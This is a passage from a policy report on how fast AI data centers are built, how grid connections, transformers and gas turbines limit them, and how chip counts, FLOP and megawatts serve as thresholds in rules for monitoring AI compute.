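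Installing 100,000 chips in four months is still very fast, and later evidence suggests that reusing a building also helps at larger scale. xAI bought a Memphis warehouse of a million square feet for Colossus 2 in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of IT power in October 2025, less than eight months after crews began clearing land beside the warehouse. It took another eight months to reach 946 megawatts. Colossus 1 had 139 megawatts when it opened, so the 122-day figure is a poor guide to how long a gigawatt takes.

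### New Carlisle, a gigawatt on farmland

Amazon built its New Carlisle site in Indiana on farmland, and Anthropic uses the chips there. The dates are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Step | Months from clearing | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9, 2024 | Clearing begins in the north | 0 | 0 |
| June 10, 2024 | Clearing begins in the south | 4 | 0 |
| June 23, 2025 | Buildings 1–7 operate | 16.5 | 398 MW |
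| December 23, 2025 | Buildings 8–11 operate | 22.5 | 626 MW |
| March 23, 2026 | Buildings 12–16 operate | 25.5 | 910 MW |
| October 19, 2026 | Buildings 17–18 operate | 32 | 1,037 MW |
| March 2028 | Buildings 19–32 operate (forecast) | 49 | 1,925 MW |

The June 2025 date depends on the 150-day assumption, since the roofs had been complete for more than five months. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with a start in either June or August.

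DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives a much shorter construction time for the same buildings. It dates the start of construction to September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. Most of the difference comes from leaving out the seven months between the first clearing and September. A rule that requires notice "before construction" would have to specify which of these dates counts as the start.

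*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives rough medians for the time from project approval to running chips: 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude earlier land permits and planning. The paper also estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Companies therefore have a strong reason to shorten construction further, which would weaken any rule that relies on slow construction.

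### How fast the largest site grows

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. It estimates that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity per watt has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, mostly because of newer chips.

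The trend in computing capacity is based on only nine records, but newer data are consistent with it. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is almost four doublings from Colossus 1's first 100,000 in just under 27 months.

Construction already under way points to slower growth. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts in 2028. If the record for site capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4,000 megawatts by May of that year. Either growth will slow, or companies will make up the difference at sites where work has barely begun. Colossus 2 went from site clearing to a gigawatt in 15.5 months, so a company could start building in early 2027 and still affect the 2028 record. Current construction sites are therefore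 a reasonable basis for forecasting about a year ahead, but a poor one for longer forecasts.

### Chinese sites

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later, in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. By August 2026, 34 months after clearing began, the site had 170 megawatts of IT power, while the Abilene data center reached 824 megawatts in 29 months.

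Colossus 2 draws about seven times as much power as Horinger, but the gap in computing capacity is larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much by the figures they used, and has about 18 times as much by the late-November estimate. Huawei's main chip at Horinger has about three-quarters of the capacity of an H100, while the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 each have about two and a half times that of an H100.

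Horinger's buildings each take about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, longer than Abilene's. But only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding district are in use, which suggests that builders there are adding space faster than operators can get chips or customers to fill it. Slow construction is therefore probably not the main reason for the gap.

Chinese announcements tend to describe a campus as it will be when finished. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts "entered operation" in August 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists it as newly operational in November, with 118 megawatts. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops (3.63 × 10^20 FLOP/s) by August, nearly four times as much as two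 years earlier, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed, the whole region has about 370,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a third of Abilene's capacity.

### What permits and satellites reveal, and when

Permits can come before any building is visible. US data centers normally need an air quality permit for their backup generators, and the application often gives the generators' capacity, the number of buildings and the owner. In May 2026 Amazon filed an application for Buildings 19–32 of its New Carlisle project, 22 months before Epoch AI expects them to operate. However, companies change their plans, and many governments do not publish such documents.

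Satellites can show cleared land within days, since free, low-resolution images arrive about every three days if the weather is clear. But the cleared land might be for a warehouse. The signs that identify an AI data center, such as rows of cooling units, appear much later. In Abilene, the first building had its cooling units in place about three months before it was fully operational.

Analysts can also tell whether a finished building is running. Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower at Horinger, and colored "ghosts" around fans, a sign that the blades were moving. At Prometheus, an infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of six tents. Such evidence helps check companies' claims. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", in a post quoted in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere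 near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of IT power that week.

Images are much worse at showing which chips a data center contains. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had revised the mix of chips it assumed. Its estimate of the site's power changed by only 1 percent.

Finding a site is harder than studying it. Epoch AI discovers most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, and uses satellites mainly to locate and measure them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise describes satellite images as one additional layer of evidence. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range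 of 30 to 79 percent. An inspectorate with more money and legal access to records should do better, but it could not rely on company announcements to find a secret project.

The methods that speed up construction also remove some of the signs analysts use to identify data centers. A factory converted into a data center needs no new roof, and Meta's tents have no backup generators. Power equipment is harder to omit. Cleanview counted 59 gas turbines in satellite images of xAI's power plant in Mississippi in May 2026, more than the 46 that state regulators had confirmed.

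### Warning time at the two sites

In the earlier example, which assumed 3 months to notice a project and 12 to decide, Colossus 1 had a warning time of −11 months. An early satellite image would have shown only an old factory with a new road.

For New Carlisle, the same assumptions give two quite different answers:

- Until the first seven buildings operate: 16.5 − 3 − 12 = 1.5 months
- Until the site reaches 1 gigawatt of facility power: 25.5 − 3 − 12 = 10.5 months

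The shorter time matters more for most purposes, because those seven buildings already held 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Colossus 1 at its opening. It is also optimistic, because inspectors might not be able to tell the site from a warehouse development until the roofs were on, about 11 months after clearing began. The warning time would then be 16.5 − 11 − 12 = −6.5 months. If inspectors read a permit like the one for Buildings 19–32 on the day it was filed, they would have 22 − 12 = 10 months of warning.

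### Fast to build, but few and easy to see

A company with a suitable building can have 100,000 chips running in four months, and one that starts on farmland can have three times that capacity in less than a year and a half. Construction at that scale doesn't have to take many years, so slow institutions can't rely on it to give them more time.

Gigawatt sites are a better target. In late November 2026, only two sites in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, had more than a gigawatt of IT power. New Carlisle has cost an estimated $39 billion so far and has 18 operating buildings in open country. Inspectors could visit every site of this size in the world within a few weeks, and the next ones can already be identified from foundations or permit applications. A single gigawatt campus would be very hard to keep secret, though a state could try to spread the same capacity over many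 small sites.

A treaty could therefore rely on finding gigawatt sites, provided that it does not list them by name. If it took four and a quarter years after signing to enter into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, most of the sites that mattered by then would not have existed when it was signed. In August 2022, four and a quarter years before November 2026, crews had begun clearing land at only one of today's five largest sites, Prometheus. The treaty would have to define the kind of site it covers and require owners to register new sites before they clear land or refit an existing building.

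## Grid connections, turbines and transformers

Developers usually request electricity before they clear land, but it can still arrive last, as it did for Meta's tents at Prometheus. Some developers wait seven years or more for grid power, longer than a chip factory takes to reach full output. Part of that time goes into making transformers and building lines, and part into paperwork and studies, which a government can speed up.

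### From request to energization

A large site gets power from the grid in four steps:

1. The developer sends the local utility a request that gives the location, the number of megawatts and the date it wants them.
2. Engineers study whether the network can carry the extra demand, and what it would need if it can't.
3. The two sides agree who pays, then the utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades, such as a substation or a new line.
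4. Technicians test the connection and energize it, which means switching it on. The site then draws more power in stages as its buildings fill with computers.

The study is strict because the grid has to keep working when something breaks. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, feed an area that uses 350 at its peak. Together they could carry 1,000, but engineers plan for the loss of one line, so the area can use only 500, which leaves room for 150 more. A 300-megawatt data center would need a third line, even though the two existing lines would almost never be full.

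Each study also depends on the requests ahead of it. If a large project withdraws, the upgrades the next project needs may change, and engineers may have to redo its study.

### The queue for power plants

Many reports on data centers quote waits from the queue for new power plants, which new electricity consumers do not join. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks that queue, found that US plants completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from connection request to commercial operation. Consumers and power plants need different connection studies, because one takes power out of the network and the other puts power in.

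The two queues still affect each other, because a data center in a region short of generation may have to wait for new plants to get through their own queue. Majkut, Garcia and colleagues point out in *Large Load Reform* that grid operators designed most of their study procedures for power plants and for gradual growth in demand. These procedures don't fit a single customer asking for a gigawatt.

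### How long consumers wait

In some US regions, developers wait as long as seven years to bring a data center online, according to Majkut and colleagues. The US median of 24 months from project approval to running chips, mentioned earlier, suggests that most completed projects got power much sooner, though it leaves out early planning. In early 2026, Google executive Marsden Hanna described what may be the longest US case, in which a utility told the company that the grid connection study alone would take 12 years.

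Waits are longer in Europe. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that data centers in the main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) waited seven to ten years on average for a grid connection, and up to 13 in some cases. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, stopped offering new connections to data centers around Dublin, and in early 2022 it expected the freeze to last until 2028. In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced the freeze with a rule that new data centers must bring generation or storage to match their demand.

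Comparable figures for China are scarce, but Huawei's site in Horinger gives a rough upper limit for one grid connection. Its first building was operating 20 months after crews began clearing land, so connecting it took at most 20 months, unless Huawei applied well before clearing began. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, so a shortage of power plants is a less likely cause of delay there.

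A quoted wait for a grid connection reflects local conditions more than national ones. A developer quoted 12 years goes to another utility. Because a training run can take place almost anywhere, the shortest wait in the country matters more to AI than the longest. Amazon had an estimated 398 megawatts running in New Carlisle less than 17 months after land clearing began, although there are seven-year waits elsewhere in the country.

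### Transformers

Power travels long distances at hundreds of thousands of volts, and a data center needs several transformers to lower that to a voltage its equipment can use. Makers build the largest transformers to order, winding the copper coils partly by hand around a core of special steel, and few factories can test them.

In a 2025 survey, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average lead times of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. The backlog at GE Vernova, which makes both turbines and grid equipment, provides a rough check. In the third quarter of 2026, its grid division had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion and revenue of $3.9 billion, according to *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026). At that rate, filling the backlog would take 42.2 ÷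 (3.9 × 4) ≈ 2.7 years. The backlog also includes switchgear and whole substations, so the close match with the survey is partly luck.

A buyer can overlap much of this lead time with other steps by ordering early. If the utility orders a transformer only after a year-long study, the two steps take 12 + 29 = 41 months. If it orders on the day the study starts, they take 29 months. A large cloud company that keeps spare transformers may not have to wait for them at all.

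### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Heavy-duty models can produce hundreds of megawatts each, while aeroderivatives, which are based on jet engines, produce tens of megawatts and are quicker to install. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market for heavy-duty turbines.

GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it had 116 gigawatts under contract, against yearly output of about 20. In the same quarter, Siemens Energy booked 15 gigawatts of new orders and shipped 6, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. Mitsubishi's backlog was 32 to 35 gigawatts. Dividing backlog by output gives a first estimate of the wait:

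| Maker | Backlog, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Backlog ÷ output | What the company says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, all contracts | 116 GW | 20 GW | 5.8 years | Mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026 |
| GE Vernova, firm orders only | 53 GW | 20 GW | 2.7 years | – |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | 4.3–4.6 years | Wait of about 3 years |

The quotient is only a rough guide, and for Siemens Energy it is a year and a half too long. One reason is that output is growing. GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises evenly between those years, the company would ship about 113 gigawatts from mid-2026 to the end of 2030 (10 + 22 + 24 + 27 + 30). It would finish delivering the 116 gigawatts early in 2031, after about four and a half years instead of 5.8.

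GE Vernova's 116-gigawatt backlog also includes 63 gigawatts of slot reservations, for which customers have paid to hold a place on the production line but have not yet ordered a turbine. Some of these customers may drop out. Other customers want delivery in 2030 because their own plants won't be ready sooner, so they add to the backlog without delaying anyone who needs a turbine next year.

Even yearly output is ambiguous. GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts of gas turbines in the second quarter, a pace of 12 a year, though it says its factories have reached an annual rate of 20. A delivered turbine also needs a foundation, a gas pipeline and a permit before it can generate power.

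*GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) reports that turbine orders had slowed by the third quarter. GE Vernova's total orders still rose to $29.3 billion, from $24.2 billion in the second quarter, and its total backlog grew from $176 billion to $197 billion. These totals can rise while turbine orders slow because they also cover services and grid equipment. GE Vernova had also said it would turn many reservations into firm orders in the second half of the year, which raises the value of orders without making the queue any longer. Even with slower orders, the queue would take years to clear, since the firm orders alone would keep the factories busy into 2029 at the current rate.

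High demand is also attracting competitors. Sonal Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian maker Ansaldo is returning to the U.S. market while the three leading companies expand production. An analyst quoted by Jaffe doubts that GE Vernova will reach 30 gigawatts unless future orders firm up. As with lithography machines, output depends on whether makers expect the boom to last.

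### How developers avoid the wait

Developers will pay a lot to get power early. *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center about $550 million. Large US gas plants have recently cost roughly $2,500 per kilowatt. At that price, a developer could build its own plant, with 30 percent spare capacity in case a unit fails, for 100,000 kW × 1.3 × $2,500 = $325 million. Excluding fuel, the plant would pay for itself if it let the data center open about seven months earlier.

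This explains why developers are planning so much on-site generation. Majkut and colleagues cite SemiAnalysis's forecast that developers will build more than 40 gigawatts of data centers with on-site generation, and the research firm Halcyon's count of 28 gigawatts of on-site gas plants in development. Both figures exceed the 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power at the sites in Epoch AI's database. Majkut and colleagues caution that many of these plants may never be finished, or will seek to join the grid over time.

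Small turbines and piston engines, many of which fit on a truck trailer, are the quickest to install. They use more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern plant, make noise and need air permits. Their queue is growing too, as GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and shipped 16. The company's gas equipment orders in the first half of 2026 were priced over 20 percent higher than those at the end of 2025.

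Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they are quieter and emit less of the pollution that makes air permits difficult. Bloom Energy, a leading supplier, can install them within a few months, but in 2025 it was still planning to reach 2 gigawatts of yearly output by the end of 2026. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, argues that fuel cells and mobile generators cost more per megawatt and more to fuel. His company sells a competing product, and his criticism matters less to a developer that would lose $550 million by waiting a year.

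Batteries can make a smaller or less reliable grid connection sufficient, but they cannot replace one because they don't generate power. Running a 100-megawatt site for four hours during a power shortage takes 400 megawatt-hours of storage, which costs $100 million at an illustrative $250 per kilowatt-hour. A battery that size could not keep the site running through a shortage that lasts for days.

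A data center can also agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. In the earlier example of two lines, the 300-megawatt site could connect without a third if it promised to drop to 150 megawatts whenever one line failed. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing US power system could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25 percent over the year, equal to about 22 hours at full load. They checked whether there was enough generation but did not model local lines, so the real figure is lower. The owner loses some computing time during the cuts. A training run can pause and resume from its last saved state, but a service that answers users' questions cannot simply stop at the evening peak.

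The remaining option is to buy a site that already has a grid connection, such as a closed factory, a bitcoin mine or an aluminum smelter. Such sites are scarce, and few have a gigawatt of capacity. Even xAI's converted factory in Memphis relied partly on gas turbines at first. This method is the hardest for inspectors to detect, because a smelter's power supply looks much the same after its owner replaces the furnaces with computers.

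### The US attempt to shorten the wait

On October 23, 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to speed up grid connections for large loads, which his proposal defined as consumers of more than 20 megawatts. He asked for final action by the end of April 2026. Wright linked fast data center construction to economic growth and US technological leadership.

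On June 18, FERC gave six regional grid operators 60 days to show that their existing rules met five criteria, rather than issuing one national rule. Together, the operators serve almost two-thirds of US demand. Majkut and colleagues describe the criteria as faster studies, protection of other customers from the costs, clear rules for on-site generation, services for consumers that can cut their demand, and quick studies of power plants built near large loads. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

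Majkut and colleagues checked each operator against each criterion and found existing rules plausibly good enough in only 6 of the 30 cases. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, came closest because it already has separate study procedures for large loads. This suggests that some of the delay elsewhere is procedural. Majkut and colleagues expect the reform to take several years and to vary by region.

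PJM runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, including northern Virginia and its cluster of data centers. It had proposed cutting supply to large consumers that did not bring matching new generation. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC also rejected PJM's proposals for an interim service and a "bring your own new capacity" option for developers.

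On November 16 the operators filed new proposals. PJM now wants to study large consumers and power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, new generation and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Almost 13 months after Wright's directive, these were still only proposals. By comparison, xAI took less than 16 months to bring Colossus 2 from the first clearing to a gigawatt.

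### Whether a wait can anchor a rule

A treaty that relied on slow grid connections to hold back AI would have a weak foundation. Connections are slow for everyone, and nobody can copy a substation. But no state has promised to keep connections slow, and the US government is trying to speed them up to preserve its lead in technology. If it cut a two-year study to one, a seven-year wait would become six. The wait for equipment would then set the pace, and manufacturers and the developers who stockpile equipment are working to shorten that too.

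FERC's difficulties show that one federal agency cannot change grid connection procedures alone. Majkut and colleagues note that utilities and state commissions decide how customers pay for new infrastructure, and FERC has no power over that. But developers can install generators or choose a better site without waiting for the dispute to end, so AI capacity would still grow even if reform failed completely.

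An export ban on power equipment would be weak for a different reason, which is replacement time. China is a major manufacturer of transformers and gets only a few percent of its electricity from gas, so losing access to Western turbines would have little effect on its data centers. The ban would also affect the wrong customers, since about 80 percent of the turbine capacity GE Vernova has under contract is for buyers other than data centers. The remaining 20 percent, about 23 gigawatts, is still more than the total facility power in Epoch AI's database.

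Connections are more useful as a source of information. If a regulator received every request above 20 megawatts on the day the developer filed it, it would have 41 months' notice of a site that needed a one-year study and then a 29-month wait for a transformer. A body that takes 12 months to decide would therefore have 29 months of warning. New Carlisle's cleared land gave less than half of that before the site reached a gigawatt. Many requests would be false alarms, because developers often ask several utilities about the same project. Waiting for a signed connection agreement would remove most of these and, if the developer signs after the study, still leave 29 − 12 = 17 months.

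Faster grid connections would shorten that warning, but a site would still have to request a connection first. A site that generates its own power might never file a request, so the rule would also have to cover large private power plants. Gas contracts, air permits and turbine makers' order books could reveal these plants, though small engines come from too many suppliers to track them all through order books.

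The 20-megawatt threshold has an advantage over one written for AI because Wright's department chose it for planning the grid, and 20 megawatts will be the same load in 2035 as today, however much chips improve. Utilities therefore have their own reason to keep collecting these requests, whether or not a treaty requires it. A steel mill's request would look much like a data center's, though, so someone would have to ask what the power is for.

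A government can also restrict data centers by refusing them grid connections. Ireland kept new data centers off Dublin's grid for about four years, far longer than any AI model has led the field, and needed no new technology to do it. The freeze depended on Irish policy and ended when the authorities changed it. A treaty could require each state to refuse connections to undeclared sites, but foreign inspectors would have to check that states complied.

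## Chip counts, computing capacity and megawatts as units in rules

A rule on AI can use megawatts, the unit utilities plan in, or it can use the number of chips, a cluster's total FLOP/s or the total FLOP in a training run. The choice of unit affects who can check the figure and how soon it goes out of date.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can measure it | What it misses | How fast its meaning changes |
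|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chips made, sold or installed | Chipmakers, packaging plants, owners, inspectors on site | The speed of each chip | Speed per chip rises about 1.6-fold a year |
| Cluster capacity (FLOP/s) | Peak speed of connected chips | The operator; outsiders only roughly | How the owner uses the chips | The largest site grows about 3.3-fold a year |
| Power (megawatts) | Electrical capacity of a site | Utilities, permit offices, satellite analysts | The efficiency of the chips and the purpose of the load | Computing per watt rises about 1.4-fold a year |
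| Training FLOP | Total arithmetic behind one model | The developer; a cloud provider, from its bills | Inference and later improvements to the model | The largest runs grow 4- to 5-fold a year |

Chip counts are the easiest of the three units to check, because inspectors can compare factory records with the racks they see. But a cap on chips allows more computing as owners replace old chips with faster ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cap would allow about seven times as much computing after four and a quarter years, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force. Drafters would also have to define "chip", since Nvidia and Huawei both sell packages that contain two processors.

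Capacity in FLOP/s accounts for differences in chip speed. An operator can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's rated speed. Outsiders usually have to estimate it from a site's power. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates for record-holding sites to fall within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity. A data center's capacity can differ from that of a training cluster, because an owner may divide one site among several jobs or link several sites for one job.

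Power is the easiest of the three units for outsiders to estimate, but a rule has to specify whether it means IT power or facility power. A site with 40 megawatts of IT power typically has about 52 megawatts of facility power, so a 50-megawatt threshold covers it only if the rule counts facility power.

Training FLOP describes a model rather than equipment, so a rule that uses it has no physical anchor. Cloud providers can calculate the total from the chip-hours they bill, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed way to count it. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Later improvements can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, while using far less compute.

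Government checks on training could also expose trade secrets. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest limiting what chips report to a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed the compute threshold.

Even specialists confuse FLOP with FLOP/s. The EU's threshold is a total of 10^25 operations, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 14 hours at peak speed. Bernabei and colleagues describe it as 10^25 operations per second, which would take about five billion H100s.

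### Thresholds in law and in bills

| Rule or bill | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023: models | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Ended in January 2025 |
| US executive order, October 2023: clusters | 10^20 FLOP/s with fast networking | Ended in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of IT power | In force |
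| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts | In force since July 2026 |
| New York Assembly Bill A11560 | 1, 5 and 20 megawatts | Passed, but not yet signed |
| Federal moratorium bill | Over 20 megawatts, with dense racks or liquid cooling | Introduced, not passed |

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule under the US order of 2023, but President Trump revoked the order four months later. If the order had stayed in force, its cluster threshold would have covered a growing number of sites. Measured at 16-bit speeds, only one site in Epoch AI's data, Colossus 1, had roughly reached the threshold in September 2024, but about 25 had by mid-June 2026.

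The EU's AI Act counts more of the computation behind a model than most estimates do, because it includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

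The EU uses a power threshold for a different purpose, energy reporting. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report figures such as their energy and water use, but exempts those used for defense and civil protection. Four or five of Nvidia's NVL72 racks would reach that threshold. An AI inspectorate could use such a register to find sites, but would have to rule out a great many ordinary data centers.

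In the United States, megawatt thresholds have spread because of local opposition to data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counts almost 400 new bills on data centers in the year to August 2026. About 11 percent of the bills in the 2026 sessions offered developers new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent in an earlier count. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, reports that 14 state legislatures had bills to restrict new data centers. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

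New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish an environmental review. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the pause doesn't cover local permits or applications that the state had already accepted as complete.

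New York's legislature had passed a broader bill on June 4. It defines a data center as a facility with a peak demand of at least 1 megawatt, and a large data center as one with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts. Some energy and labor duties apply from 5 megawatts. The bill was still on its way to Hochul on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

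The federal bill is stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance (Daly (2026), *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

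New York's order shows that a government can apply a megawatt threshold on the day it signs the rule. But the order's stated reasons are mostly the grid, water and local nuisance, so the state could lift the order once it has dealt with those, regardless of how capable AI is by then.

### Converting one threshold into chips and megawatts

The cluster threshold in the 2023 order shows how the units relate. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

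- Chips: 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000
- Facility power at 1.4 kilowatts per chip: 101,000 × 1.4 ≈ 141,000 kilowatts, or roughly 140 megawatts

The estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 is twice what the chip itself draws, and it is probably too low for many sites. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power by 2.5 to get facility power, which gives 1.75 kilowatts per H100 and 177 megawatts for the cluster.

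Each building at the Abilene site has about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 147 megawatts of facility power, or 2.94 kilowatts per chip. Blackwell chips are more recent than the H100 and about two and a half times as fast.

- Chips: 10^20 ÷ (2.5 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 40,400
- Facility power: 40,400 × 2.94 ≈ 119,000 kilowatts, or 119 megawatts

The number of chips falls by 60 percent between the two generations. With Epoch AI's multiplier, the H100 cluster needs 177 megawatts, and power falls by about a third. Without that adjustment, the fall in power appears to be only 16 percent, because the calculations use different overheads.

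The number format matters even more. Chips can do more operations a second on shorter numbers, and the 2023 order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their length. The number of chips that reach 10^20 operations a second therefore depends on which line of the specification sheet a company uses:

| Number format | H100 chips | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 40,400 |
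| 8-bit | 50,500 | 20,200 |
| 4-bit | – | 10,100 |

A company with 30,000 Blackwell chips could measure their speed at 16 bits and claim that its cluster is too small to report, although at 8 bits the cluster would exceed the threshold by about half. A rule should therefore name the number format. That definition could last a few years, since Epoch AI finds that new formats took three to four years to come into wide use. US export rules for chips solve the problem more neatly by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 gets about the same score at 16 bits as at 8, because 989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8. The method works as long as halving the length doubles the speed.

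Total FLOP is less affected by this problem. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers finishes sooner but performs about as many operations, so it cannot avoid a training threshold by switching.

### How a megawatt limit loosens

A fixed limit in megawatts loosens as chips do more work per watt. The rate of about 1.4-fold a year comes from Epoch AI's two trends for the largest data center, with computing capacity doubling every 7 months and IT power every 10:

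2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) ≈ 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

After four and a quarter years, a 100-megawatt site could have about four and a half times as much computing capacity as when the limit was written.

This calculation assumes that both trends continue and that they describe comparable sites, although the site with the most power does not always have the most computing capacity. It also assumes that owners install the newest chips. A site that keeps its old chips gains no computing capacity, so the ban on upgrades in Sanders's bill matters as much as its ban on new buildings. The figures are for peak 8-bit speed and IT power, so they leave out any savings from better cooling.

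The two trends are not independent, either. Epoch AI derives most of its capacity estimates from a site's power and the efficiency of the best-selling chips, so dividing capacity growth by power growth partly recovers the chip efficiency used to make the estimates. The capacity trend is also uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the data to reflect likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold a year, at which capacity would have grown no faster than power, to 5.1-fold.

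xAI disclosed the chips at its two Colossus sites, so they provide a cleaner check. Colossus 1 opened with about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in late November 2026, which means the ratio grew 1.25-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies the same rate, since performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power doubled. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a higher rate of about 1.4-fold a year for AI hardware in general, and the earlier estimate was 1.6-fold. Over four and a quarter years, a rate of 1.25 would loosen the limit 2.6-fold, and a rate of 1.6 about 7-fold.

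Even the fastest of these rates is much slower than the growth of the largest sites. A megawatt limit therefore stays meaningful longer than most numbers in AI, but the computing it allows is likely to double every two to three years. Better algorithms would weaken the limit further.

### Which sites a threshold covers

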